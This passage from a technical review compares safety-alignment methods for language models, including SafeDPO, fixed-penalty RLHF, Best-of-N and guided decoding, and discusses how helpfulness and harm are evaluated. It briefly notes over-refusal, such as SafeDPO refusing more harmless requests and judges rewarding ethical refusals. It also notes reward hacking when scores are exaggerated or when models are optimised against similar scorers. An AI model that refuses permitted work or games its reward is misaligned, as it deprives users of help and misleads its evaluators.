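SafeDPO approximates this policy without a reward model or a cost model. It needs only pairs of responses, a helpfulness ranking for each pair and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. Before training, it edits the pairs by three rules:

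- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe response becomes the winner.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

The last rule would have removed 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF data. When every pair for a prompt contains two unsafe answers, SafeDPO learns nothing from that prompt.

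SafeDPO trains on the edited pairs with the DPO loss, but when a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, it subtracts a margin Δ from the difference inside σ. That difference is zero before training, so the loss on the pair starts at 0.69 without a margin and at about 10 with Δ = 10. At β = 0.1, the loss with this margin falls to 0.69 only when the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ relative to the reference model.

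The margin Δ doesn't change the ideal policy. In the edited data, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, whatever Δ is. A larger Δ increases the gradient on these pairs and keeps it large for longer.

#### How large a finite penalty needs to be

No λ appears in SafeDPO, but Kim and colleagues connect the ban to an ordinary penalty. Suppose that we subtract a fixed amount C from the reward of every unsafe response. They prove that the ideal policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of at most ε once

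C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and δ is the smallest probability that the reference model gives to safe responses on any prompt.

In the proof, the unsafe responses have a total weight before rescaling of at most (1 − δ) · exp((r_max − C)/β), which is what they would have if they all had the highest reward. The safe responses have a total weight of at least δ · exp(r_min/β). Dividing the first weight by the second gives an upper bound on the odds of an unsafe response. Setting that bound to ε/(1 − ε) and taking logarithms gives the formula.

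In the three-response example, rewards run from −1 to 2, a range of 3, and the reference model gives a safe response two-thirds of the time. The table shows the C that the formula requires for this example and some variations of it.

| β | Safe share of reference model, δ | Allowed unsafe probability, ε | Required C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1% | 6.90 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.0001% | 16.12 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 14.50 |
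| 0.1 | 2/3 | 1% | 3.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 5.07 |

The formula gives a larger C than necessary. For the case in the top row, a direct calculation shows that 5.47 is enough. At β = 0.1, the value used in the SafeDPO experiments, most of the required penalty comes from the range of rewards, and a much stricter ε adds little. If rewards ranged over 40 points, the C in the fourth row would rise from 3.39 to about 40.4, because the penalty has to outweigh the largest helpfulness advantage an unsafe answer could have.

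The result depends on δ being above zero. If the reference model had no chance of answering some prompt safely, no penalty could help, though Kim and colleagues point out that a refusal is nearly always possible. The result also applies only to the ideal policy, and it counts a response as unsafe only if it is labeled unsafe.

#### What the trained model achieves

Kim and colleagues trained and tested SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They started from a version of Alpaca-7B that they had already fine-tuned on the same data, and set Δ to 10. Their cost model classified 97.24% of SafeDPO's responses as harmless, and GPT-4 classified all the responses as harmless. With reference models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the share of harmless responses stayed between 95.5% and 97.9%.

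Comparisons with other ways of using the labels suggest that the swap accounts for much of SafeDPO's gain in harmlessness. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings gave a harmless ratio of 38.6%. Removing every pair with an unsafe winner raised it only to 50.5%, and training on the safety rankings alone raised it to 76.8%. SafeDPO scored 4.86 for helpfulness, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the model trained only for helpfulness scores 10.

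The 97% figure is less precise than it looks. Dai and colleagues, who built the cost model used in this test, found that it matched human safety labels 85.83% of the time, so a difference of one or two points between methods could easily come from the cost model's errors.

### Fixed penalties in CS-RLHF and BSO

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on average cost but hold λ constant throughout training. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

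E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − τ, 0)

together with the usual KL penalty. The safety penalty is zero as long as the average cost is within the limit. Under the ordinary score r − λc, by contrast, a model that is already safe enough still gains by becoming safer, even if its answers become less helpful.

In theory, this makes choosing λ too high less risky. λ* is the shadow price of the limit, and because the ideal problem is concave, each unit over the limit improves the rest of the objective by at most λ*. With any fixed λ above λ*, the penalty for a violation therefore exceeds the gain, and the ideal policy stays within the limit.

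Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require knowing λ*. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the highest possible reward, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This is because a larger violation would make the objective negative, while a policy within the limit scores at least zero. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they range from −R_max to R_max, λ must be twice as large for the same argument to hold.

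The guarantee also requires a large λ in practice. The CS-RLHF cost model scores each response from 0 to 1. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 would require a λ of 200. Pandit and colleagues instead choose a moderate λ by experiment, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model they trained.

Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. They argue that rankings can distort the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their toy example, five responses are enough for a safe response to get a positive cost merely because others are safer.

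Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). With ties counted as half a win, CS-RLHF won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. These gains are modest, and the fixed penalty may not be responsible for them, because CS-RLHF also changes the cost model. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

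Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, apply a fixed penalty to the safety label instead of to a graded cost. Their objective uses the score

r(x, y) − C · s(x, y)

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. From the tilted policy for this score, they work out how likely one response should be relative to another. The ratio depends on the reference model, the helpfulness rankings and, when only one response is unsafe, a factor of e^(C/β) in favour of the safe one. Training moves the model's own ratios towards these targets.

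BSO measures the mismatch between two ratios using a family of functions called Bregman divergences. One member of the family gives the SafeDPO loss, with Δ in the role of C. This suggests that SafeDPO's margin is a finite safety penalty, but only if the pairs are left unedited. Nguyen and colleagues found that a large C made training unstable, so they swap and discard pairs as SafeDPO does and use a C of 30 in the loss. After that editing, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, and the loss is lowest when the gap between them is infinite. In practice, BSO therefore aims at the same ban as SafeDPO, and C controls how strongly training pushes towards it.

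The two methods differ in how much weight they give each pair. In SafeDPO the weight can't exceed 1, however badly the model ranks the pair, but in the version of BSO used for the experiments it grows without limit. Taken literally, the BSO formula gives a pair with one safe and one unsafe response a starting weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for two safe responses. The training code caps the size of each update, so a single mixed pair would determine almost all of its batch's update.

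Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. At both sizes, it combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO did, according to the same public scorers that Kim and colleagues used. The paper plots the main comparison without giving numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. BSO more clearly reduces the compute needed for training. The 3-billion-parameter model took about 45 minutes to train on one GPU, whereas a round of Safe RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs.

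### Changing, fixed and infinite penalties

In the three-response example, the ideal policy for an average limit of 0 still gives the full harmful answer 37% of the time, whether the designer calculates λ in advance or corrects it between rounds. Banning responses with a positive cost removes that answer, and the policy then gives the partial answer 88% of the time and refuses 12% of the time.

A ban differs from a very large λ on a graded cost. As λ grows, the score r − λc increasingly favours the refusal over the partial answer, because the refusal's cost is −2 and the partial answer's is −1. A ban treats both as safe and scores them only on helpfulness. It gives an average reward of 0.76 and an average cost of −1.12, both better than the 0.60 and −0.97 at λ = 1. But it also moves the policy further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.73 instead of 0.27. Trained networks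 only approximate this ideal, and Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO refused more harmless requests than the methods that limit the average cost.

A changing λ can adjust if the model is safer or more harmful than expected, but it needs a limit set on a meaningful cost scale. A fixed λ gives training a stable target, but any error in it stays in the weights until the model is retrained. A ban needs no estimate of λ and relies entirely on the safety labels. It treats mildly harmful answers the same as dangerous ones, and it gives designers no way to accept a little more risk for a more helpful model.

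## Methods that apply the penalty while generating text

An inference-time method stores the penalty coefficient λ in the software that runs the model rather than in the model's weights, so a developer can change it between requests. The frozen model generates candidate text, and the software uses the combined score r − λc to select what the user sees. Best-of-N applies this score to complete responses, while token-level guided decoding applies it at each token as the response is generated.

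### Best-of-N

For each prompt, Best-of-N works as follows:

1. Sample N complete responses independently from the reference model.
2. Score each response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Compute r − λc for each response.
4. Return the response with the highest combined score.

If the N samples include all three answers from the earlier example, the full harmful answer scores 2 − 2λ, the partial answer scores 1 + λ, and the refusal scores −1 + 2λ.

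| λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Response returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | Full answer |
| 0.447 | 1.11 | 1.45 | −0.11 | Partial answer |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Partial answer |
| 3 | −4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Refusal |

The choice switches from the full answer to the partial one at λ = 1/3, and from the partial answer to the refusal at λ = 2. These switching points differ between prompts, so the average cost over many prompts changes more smoothly with λ.

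The main drawback is computation. With N = 20, the value Chittepu and colleagues use, the model writes 20 responses for every one it returns, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished and scored.

### How close Best-of-N comes to the tilted policy

The calibration assumes the tilted policy, but Best-of-N follows a different one, which has no β. Instead, N determines how far the output moves from the reference model. The table compares the two policies in the three-response example, with λ = 0.447 and a limit of 0.

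| Policy | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.370 | 0.520 | 0.110 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.111 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.185 | 0.802 | 0.012 | −0.46 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.000 | −1.00 | 1.10 |

Best-of-2 happens to come close to the tilted policy. Best-of-20 nearly always has a partial answer among its samples and returns it, so its average cost is far below the limit. Any λ just above 1/3 would have given Best-of-20 the same result, so 0.447 is larger than necessary for that method.

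λ* has an exact expected-cost interpretation for the tilted policy. This carries over to Best-of-N only as far as N and the β used in calibration produce similar policies, so Chittepu and colleagues overstate it when they call the interpretation exact for methods such as Best-of-N. A mismatch between the two policies may explain part of the 0.13 by which Best-of-20 undershot most of the limits in their sweep.

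#### The bound on KL divergence

There is a simple formula for how far Best-of-N can move from the reference model. Suppose that each response has a tiny probability and that no two scores tie. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than the one returned. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is the KL divergence:

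KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 0.19 for N = 2, 2.05 for N = 20 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. When some responses have a substantial probability, these values are upper bounds, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter ones. In the three-response example, the divergence at N = 20 is only 1.10, because divergence from a policy with three equally likely responses can't exceed log 3.

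#### Responses that the reference model rarely gives

Best-of-N can only return a response that it has sampled. If the reference model gives a response with probability p, the chance of seeing it among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. Best-of-20 returns a one-in-a-million response with probability at most 1 in 50,000, however high its score. The tilted policy does not have this limit, and at β = 0.1, a 2-point advantage in combined score multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If a model almost never declines a dangerous request helpfully, fine-tuning could in principle teach it to, but Best-of-N would rarely sample such a reply.

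An imperfect scorer makes it harder to benefit from good responses that the reference model rarely gives. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case any method loses at least ¼√(C·ε²) in true reward compared with a target policy. Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and C measures how rarely the reference model produces what the target policy produces. If the target policy always gives one particular response, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference model gives it. For a response with a probability of 1% and a typical scoring error (ε) of 0.1, the worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.25 points of reward. More samples can't remove this loss, and a very large N can increase it because the scorer is more likely to overrate one of the responses.

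#### What the convergence results imply

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that Best-of-N becomes close to the optimum under a KL limit as responses get longer, in a simplified setting where the optimum treats tokens as independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to text in which tokens depend on earlier ones. But N has to grow as e^(mδ), where m is the response length and δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. For 100 tokens and a δ of 0.1, that means about 22,000 samples, so the result gives little reason to expect Best-of-20 to be close to the optimum. The theorem also concerns the difference per token, so the total difference can still grow with length.

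Small changes to the selection step bring best-of-N sampling closer to the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The average score of the chosen response approaches the tilted policy's with a relative error of order 1/N. *ExpBoN* (2026) adds exponentially distributed noise to each response's score/β and returns the response with the highest total, which makes the gap to the tilted policy shrink exponentially with N.

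In the three-response example, with β = 1 and λ = 0.447, ExpBoN with 20 samples would match the tilted policy to within about one part in a billion. But it would give the full harmful answer 37% of the time, compared with 0.03% for ordinary Best-of-20. A closer match brings the effect of λ* closer to what the calibration assumes, but doesn't by itself make the output safer.

The tilted policy can also preserve more of the reference model's habits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, compared with 88% for Best-of-20. Wang and colleagues propose exaggerating the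 difference between the scores. Changing them to 0 and 3 raises the tilted policy's share of neutral responses to 69%, though they warn that too much exaggeration encourages reward hacking.

### Guiding each token

Token-level guided decoding avoids writing many complete responses. At each step, it gives every candidate for the next token the value

log π_ref(next token | text so far) + w · s(text so far + next token)

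where s is a score for the unfinished response and w sets the strength of the guidance. The decoder then takes the token with the highest value, or samples tokens with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(w · s). Suppose that the reference model would begin its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, and that the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. With w = 2, the probabilities become 35% and 65%.

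To apply a safety penalty, the developer sets s to a version of r − λc. This is difficult because r and c are defined for complete responses, and the first few words of an answer rarely show whether it will be harmful.

The tilted policy does imply a correct probability for each next token. To find it, we would add up the tilted probabilities of all the complete responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, then divide by the total for all those that begin with the text so far. Substituting the tilted-policy formula gives

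π_λ(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) · A(text so far + next token)

where A is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every way in which the reference model might finish the response. With only 50 possible tokens at each of 100 remaining steps, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to finish. As Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, point out, the sum grows exponentially with length, so practical decoders replace A with something cheaper.

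λ* is only a heuristic for token-level methods because the decoder doesn't sample from the tilted policy, so its average cost may be above or below τ. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also set w to 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5, but they don't state the β used to compute λ*, so the two values may differ.

### Scoring an unfinished response

#### ARGS

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the simplest approach and scores unfinished responses with a scorer trained on complete ones. At each step, it appends each of the k most likely tokens in turn, scores the resulting text and combines that score with the language model's own score for the token.

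Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They used a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with k = 10 and w = 1.5. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Some increase was to be expected, because the same reward model guided the decoding and measured the improvement. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding 64.33% of the time.

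As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and very strong guidance made the text less coherent. Researchers still choose w by hand. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, sets w to 0.5 for the safety benchmarks HEx-PHI and XSTest and to 1.0 for HH-RLHF.

#### PARGS

Rashid and colleagues prove that a scorer trained only on complete responses can give an unfinished one any score, because the training loss never includes unfinished text. In an extreme case, a scorer could rank complete responses perfectly but give every unfinished one zero, so ARGS would have no effect until the last token.

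Their method, PARGS, trains the scorer on beginnings of responses. If annotators preferred response A to response B, PARGS treats the first i tokens of A as better than the first i tokens of B, for various values of i. This label is often wrong, since a harmful answer can begin as harmlessly as a safe one. With enough data, however, the errors average out, and the scorer learns the probability that a response with one beginning would be preferred to a response with another. But it learns this from the continuations in the preference dataset, which may differ from the ones the frozen model would write.

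Rashid and colleagues measured results with a separate reward model on 100 samples per task. On Reddit post summarisation, PARGS scored 2.36, ahead of ARGS at 1.57 and close to Best-of-10 at 2.2. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the task closer to safety, Best-of-10 scored 0.17, PARGS −0.88 and ARGS −0.97. The difference between PARGS and ARGS was well within the standard error of about 0.19. On this task, PARGS added about 47% to the model's computation because its scorer was one-twentieth the model's size, while Best-of-10 added 900%.

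#### CD-Q

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the future. Their CD-Q estimates V, the average final score if the reference model writes the rest of the response. For a finished response, V is simply the score. For an unfinished one, it must equal the average V after one more token:

V(text so far) = Σ π_ref(next token | text so far) · V(text so far + next token)

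Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. Mudgal and colleagues prove that guiding the model with the true V is optimal for an objective in which the guidance affects only one token and the reference model generates the rest.

CD-Q still differs from the tilted policy, which uses an average of exponentials. Suppose one token leads to final scores of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to a score of 1. V is 1 for both, so CD-Q treats them equally. At β = 1, the tilted policy favours the first token by a factor of 1.54, because it can steer later tokens towards the response that scores 2.

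The ordinary average, though, lets a developer change λ without retraining. The average of r − λc is the average of r minus λ times the average of c, so a developer can train one value function for reward and one for cost, as Chittepu and colleagues did, and combine them using any λ. An average of exponentials doesn't separate this way and would need a new scorer for every λ.

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Guiding single tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over their baselines. Sampling several blocks of text, keeping the one with the highest V and continuing from there worked much better but didn't match Best-of-N. This may be partly because V is hard to learn. When used to score complete responses, CD-Q matched human preferences 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model it learned from.

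Chittepu and colleagues guided all three methods with r − λc and found that CD-Q performed best, which they attribute to its estimate of future score. Scorers from the Safe RLHF project still rated the responses from all three as less helpful than the unguided model's. Rashid and colleagues had found that controlled decoding performed worse than both ARGS and PARGS, but they used a variant that learns V from the final scores of sampled responses.

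### SITAlign and a new λ at every token

Using one λ for all prompts gives the safety penalty the same weight for dangerous and innocent requests. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, instead requires expected harmlessness to reach a threshold at each step of each response. Within that limit, it maximises expected helpfulness, with a KL penalty. If the likely continuations are already safe enough, λ is zero and no safety penalty applies.

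At each step, SITAlign takes 10 candidate tokens, has a baseline model finish the response from each one, and scores the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. These scores give an estimate of λ, which SITAlign uses to reweight the candidates before sampling one. A full search for λ at every token would be too slow, so the method approximates the dual function by a parabola at λ = 0 and takes the lowest point. With a single cost limit, this gives

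λ ≈ max(0, β · (average cost at λ = 0 − τ) / variance of cost at λ = 0)

If the three responses in the earlier example were candidate tokens, the approximation would give λ = 0.53 instead of the exact 0.447. The error can be larger when the required λ is far from zero. Generating the completions also takes a lot of compute, since a 100-token response requires 1,000 of them even with one completion per candidate.

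The main safety experiment used Zephyr-7B-β on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the harmlessness threshold of −12 described earlier. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the baseline model's. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% above that of MOD, a decoding method that combines the two objectives with fixed weights. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so the test doesn't show that SITAlign is more helpful at the same level of safety. At the −12 threshold, SITAlign matched or beat the baseline on harmlessness only half the time. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness at first, then had little effect, while helpfulness kept falling.

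### Safety Game and black-box models

ARGS, PARGS, CD-Q and SITAlign all change token probabilities inside the decoder, which many companies don't let their customers do. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, work from outside the model. Their method takes a set of candidate responses, adds a safe fallback such as a refusal, and measures how much more helpful (M) and how much riskier (Δ) each candidate is than the fallback. It then chooses probabilities for the candidates that

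maximise the average of M, subject to the average of Δ ≤ T

where T is a risk budget for that prompt. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves almost instantly for a few candidates. There is no KL penalty.

With the refusal as the fallback, the full answer in the three-response example has M = 3 and Δ = 4, and the partial answer has M = 2 and Δ = 1. A budget of 1 gives the partial answer every time, while a budget of 2 gives the full harmful answer a third of the time. Each extra unit of budget then adds 1/3 to average helpfulness, so the shadow price is 1/3, the same λ at which Best-of-N switches between those two answers. For developers who need repeatable output, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest returning the candidate with the highest probability, but this can exceed the budget. With a budget of T = 3, the full answer has a probability of two-thirds, so this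 rule would always return it, with an extra risk of 4.

By default, Safety Game has the model score its own candidates. It prompts the model with yes-or-no questions about whether each response is helpful and whether it could be harmful, and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as scores. Some commercial interfaces don't reveal these probabilities, but a developer can use a separate scorer. If every risk score is within ε of the true risk, lowering the budget by 2ε guarantees that the true average risk stays within T.

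Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested five models on four benchmarks, and Safety Game was best or tied for best in 14 of the 20 combinations. This comparison favours Safety Game because most of the competing methods ranked responses by likelihood or correctness, without using a risk score. A fairer test used SORRY-Bench, which pairs each of 440 unsafe requests with 16 existing responses. Safety Game and a simple filter both used risk scores from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The filter removed responses above a risk threshold and returned the most helpful of the rest. At its best threshold, the filter chose a safe response for 338 requests, compared with 419 for Safety Game. A response counted as safe if human annotators had labelled it a refusal, so these counts don't measure helpfulness.

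Safety Game's results depend heavily on the scorer. When Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored the SORRY-Bench responses itself, Safety Game chose harmful ones 41.5% of the time, more often than any competing method. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to the model's poorly calibrated risk scores, since the same selection rule worked well with Llama Guard.

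## Measuring helpfulness and harmfulness together

Evaluators have to score helpfulness as well as safety, because a count of safe responses doesn't measure how much a safety penalty reduces helpfulness. They have to score both on the same responses, because separate averages don't show how often a response is both helpful and safe. For example, half of one model's responses might be helpful but harmful, and the other half harmless refusals. Half of a second model's responses might be helpful and safe, and the other half useless and harmful. Each model is helpful 50% of the time and safe 50% of the time, but the first never gives a response that is both.

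Measuring helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts can also hide the trade-off between them. If a developer measures helpfulness on cooking questions and harmlessness on questions about weapons, the helpfulness score will barely drop, because the penalty hardly affects the cooking answers.

### Reading a plot of the two scores

Researchers usually plot average helpfulness against average harmfulness, with a point for each method. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If one method is more helpful and the other is less harmful, neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much harm the developer will accept.

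A method can be a poor choice even if no other single method dominates it. Suppose that method A has an average helpfulness of 2 and an average cost of −4, method B has 6 and 0, and method C has 3 and −2. Neither A nor B dominates C. But a developer who flips a coin for each prompt to choose between A and B gets an average helpfulness of 4 and an average cost of −2, which is more helpful than C with the same average cost.

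A single point can mislead because changing λ or the cost limit moves most methods along a curve. A method that looks too cautious at one setting might outperform the others at another. In the LARA experiments on Llama, Chittepu and colleagues show Best-of-N at three penalty weights (0, 0.6 and 2.0) but each fine-tuned method at only one setting, since every extra point would require another training run. In one comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 and found that Safe RLHF, which adjusts λ during training, did better than the curve through those models.

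Repeating a training run with a different random seed can also change a method's helpfulness and harmfulness scores. In the main SafeDPO comparison, Kim and colleagues report a helpfulness of 4.23 and an average cost of −3.63 for Safe RLHF. When they trained it with three random seeds, the means were 3.25 and −2.66, with standard errors of 0.54 and 0.63. SafeDPO varied much less, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.13.

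### Average cost, harmless ratio and worst cases

The harmfulness axis can show average cost or the harmless ratio. Average cost reflects how harmful each response is, while the harmless ratio is only the share of responses that the evaluator judges safe, usually those with a cost of zero or less. Neither measure describes the worst response. The table shows two invented models answering the same ten prompts.

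| Model | Costs of its ten responses | Average cost | Harmless ratio | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at −2, one at 8 | −1.0 | 90% | 8 |
| B | Seven at −4, three at 1 | −2.5 | 70% | 1 |

Model A has the better harmless ratio, but B has the better average cost and worst case. If the cost of A's nine safe responses fell from −2 to −5, A's average would drop to −3.7 and beat B's, even though its one dangerous answer would be just as dangerous. A model can therefore improve its average cost by making safe answers even safer, which may be worth nothing to users.

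This kind of reversal happens with real models. Kim and colleagues found that 88.97% of Safe RLHF's responses were harmless, compared with 85.46% for P-SACPO, another fine-tuning method. Yet P-SACPO had the lower average cost, at −4.16 compared with −3.63 for Safe RLHF.

The harmless ratio needs a cost scale with a meaningful zero, and it counts a rude remark and bomb-making instructions as equal failures. Average cost has neither problem, but a few terrible responses can have little effect on it. A developer who cares about those responses has to report them separately, for example as the average cost of the worst 1% of responses.

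Rare failures are also hard to find. GPT-4 judged all 798 of SafeDPO's test responses to be harmless. Even if GPT-4 never made mistakes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or one response in 270, at 95% confidence. GPT-4 does make mistakes, though, and people who labelled a smaller sample of SafeDPO's responses called 5.7% of them unsafe.

### Trained scorers

The studies closest to LARA mostly rely on two public scorers, beaver-7b-unified-reward and beaver-7b-unified-cost. Dai and colleagues trained them on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF to compare models from different rounds on one scale. On test data, the reward model agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful in 73.95% of pairs, and the cost model agreed about which was more harmful in 70.44%. The cost model also matched 85.83% of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

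Chittepu and colleagues call these the "gold" models and use them to grade responses to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen. Their main advantages are speed and consistency. Averaging over a thousand prompts also removes most of the random error in individual scores, so a scorer that misorders more than a quarter of pairs can still rank methods correctly. However, averaging can't remove errors that all go in the same direction.

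Agreement with labels is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) finds that scorers insensitive to the quality they are supposed to measure still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An agreement rate of 70% is not far above that range, though the comparison is rough because the datasets are different.

The cost model's 85.83% test accuracy is hard to apply to a new model. If the cost model mislabelled 14.17% of safe responses and 14.17% of unsafe ones, even a perfectly safe model would have a harmless ratio of only 85.83%. SafeDPO scored about 97%, so the cost model's errors on SafeDPO's responses must follow a different pattern. Clear refusals may be easier to classify, or the cost model may miss harm in SafeDPO's style of answer, and the test accuracy is not enough to tell which.

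Trained scorers are least reliable when they grade a method that was optimised against a similar scorer. Kim and colleagues show this by grading the same methods with an older pair of public scorers, nearly identical to those Safe RLHF trains against. The older scorers rated Safe RLHF the most helpful method and gave it an average cost of −11.82, compared with −7.65 for SafeDPO. The unified scorers put SafeDPO ahead on both measures.

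LARA avoids the most obvious version of this problem by using one pair of scorers to select responses and the unified pair to grade them. But both pairs learned from data that overlapping teams collected by similar methods. If the two pairs share mistakes, Best-of-N will tend to pick responses that both overrate, and the measured improvement will be larger than the real one.

### Judge models

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that researchers prompt to grade responses. Kim and colleagues wrote separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness prompt lists nine factors, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, and uses a scale of 1 to 10. The harmlessness prompt lists 14 kinds of harm and uses a scale of 0 to 10. Chittepu and colleagues reused these prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but set both scales to 1 to 10.

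GPT-4 scored helpfulness and harmfulness using separate prompts, but it did not judge them independently. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the best scams for taking people's money. One model lists eight scams and explains how each works. The SafeDPO model advises against scams and suggests legal ways to earn money. GPT-4 gave the list 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and the SafeDPO reply 8.

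The same pattern appears in the averages. Across the eight methods that Kim and colleagues compare, GPT-4's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate at 0.99, so they rank the methods almost identically. The unified scorers' averages for the same methods correlate at −0.41.

*Recent work on judges* suggests that this is common.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models, including GPT-4o-mini, compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They instructed the judges not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Scoring each criterion on its own changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of models. Few of the benchmark's questions raise safety issues, so the results are weaker evidence about how judges score answers to dangerous requests.

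*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) gives more direct evidence that LLM judges treat safety as quality. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers to their own question. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. After adjusting for length and other factors, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users but only 12 with GPT-4o. For refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current news, the penalty was 20 points with both users and GPT-4o. So GPT-4o is more lenient than users toward refusals that cite ethics, but not toward unhelpful answers in general.

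Judges can also confuse the two qualities in the other direction. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) finds that judges are good at recognising refusals but often rate a reply as harmful because it agrees to help, even when the reply contains nothing useful. Such replies received an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 under one standard prompt, despite its instructions to treat them as harmless.

Scores also depend on the judge's design. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models as judges and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But when judges marked answers right or wrong, switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Absolute scores from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

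### Human evaluation

Kim and colleagues also ran a human study. Three models each gave two responses to 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test data, and five annotators who had passed a screening test labelled the responses for safety and helpfulness. The table shows their labels beside the automatic scores from the main comparison, which used the full set of test prompts.

| Model | Helpful, people | Safe, people | Helpfulness, trained scorer | Harmless, trained scorer | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Harmless, GPT-4 |
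|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.868 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 45.49% | 4.25 | 53.01% |
| Trained only for helpfulness | not tested | not tested | 10.00 | 37.59% | 4.32 | 43.36% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.497 | 0.932 | 4.23 | 88.97% | 7.68 | 96.62% |
| SafeDPO | 0.499 | 0.943 | 4.61 | 96.87% | 8.14 | 100% |

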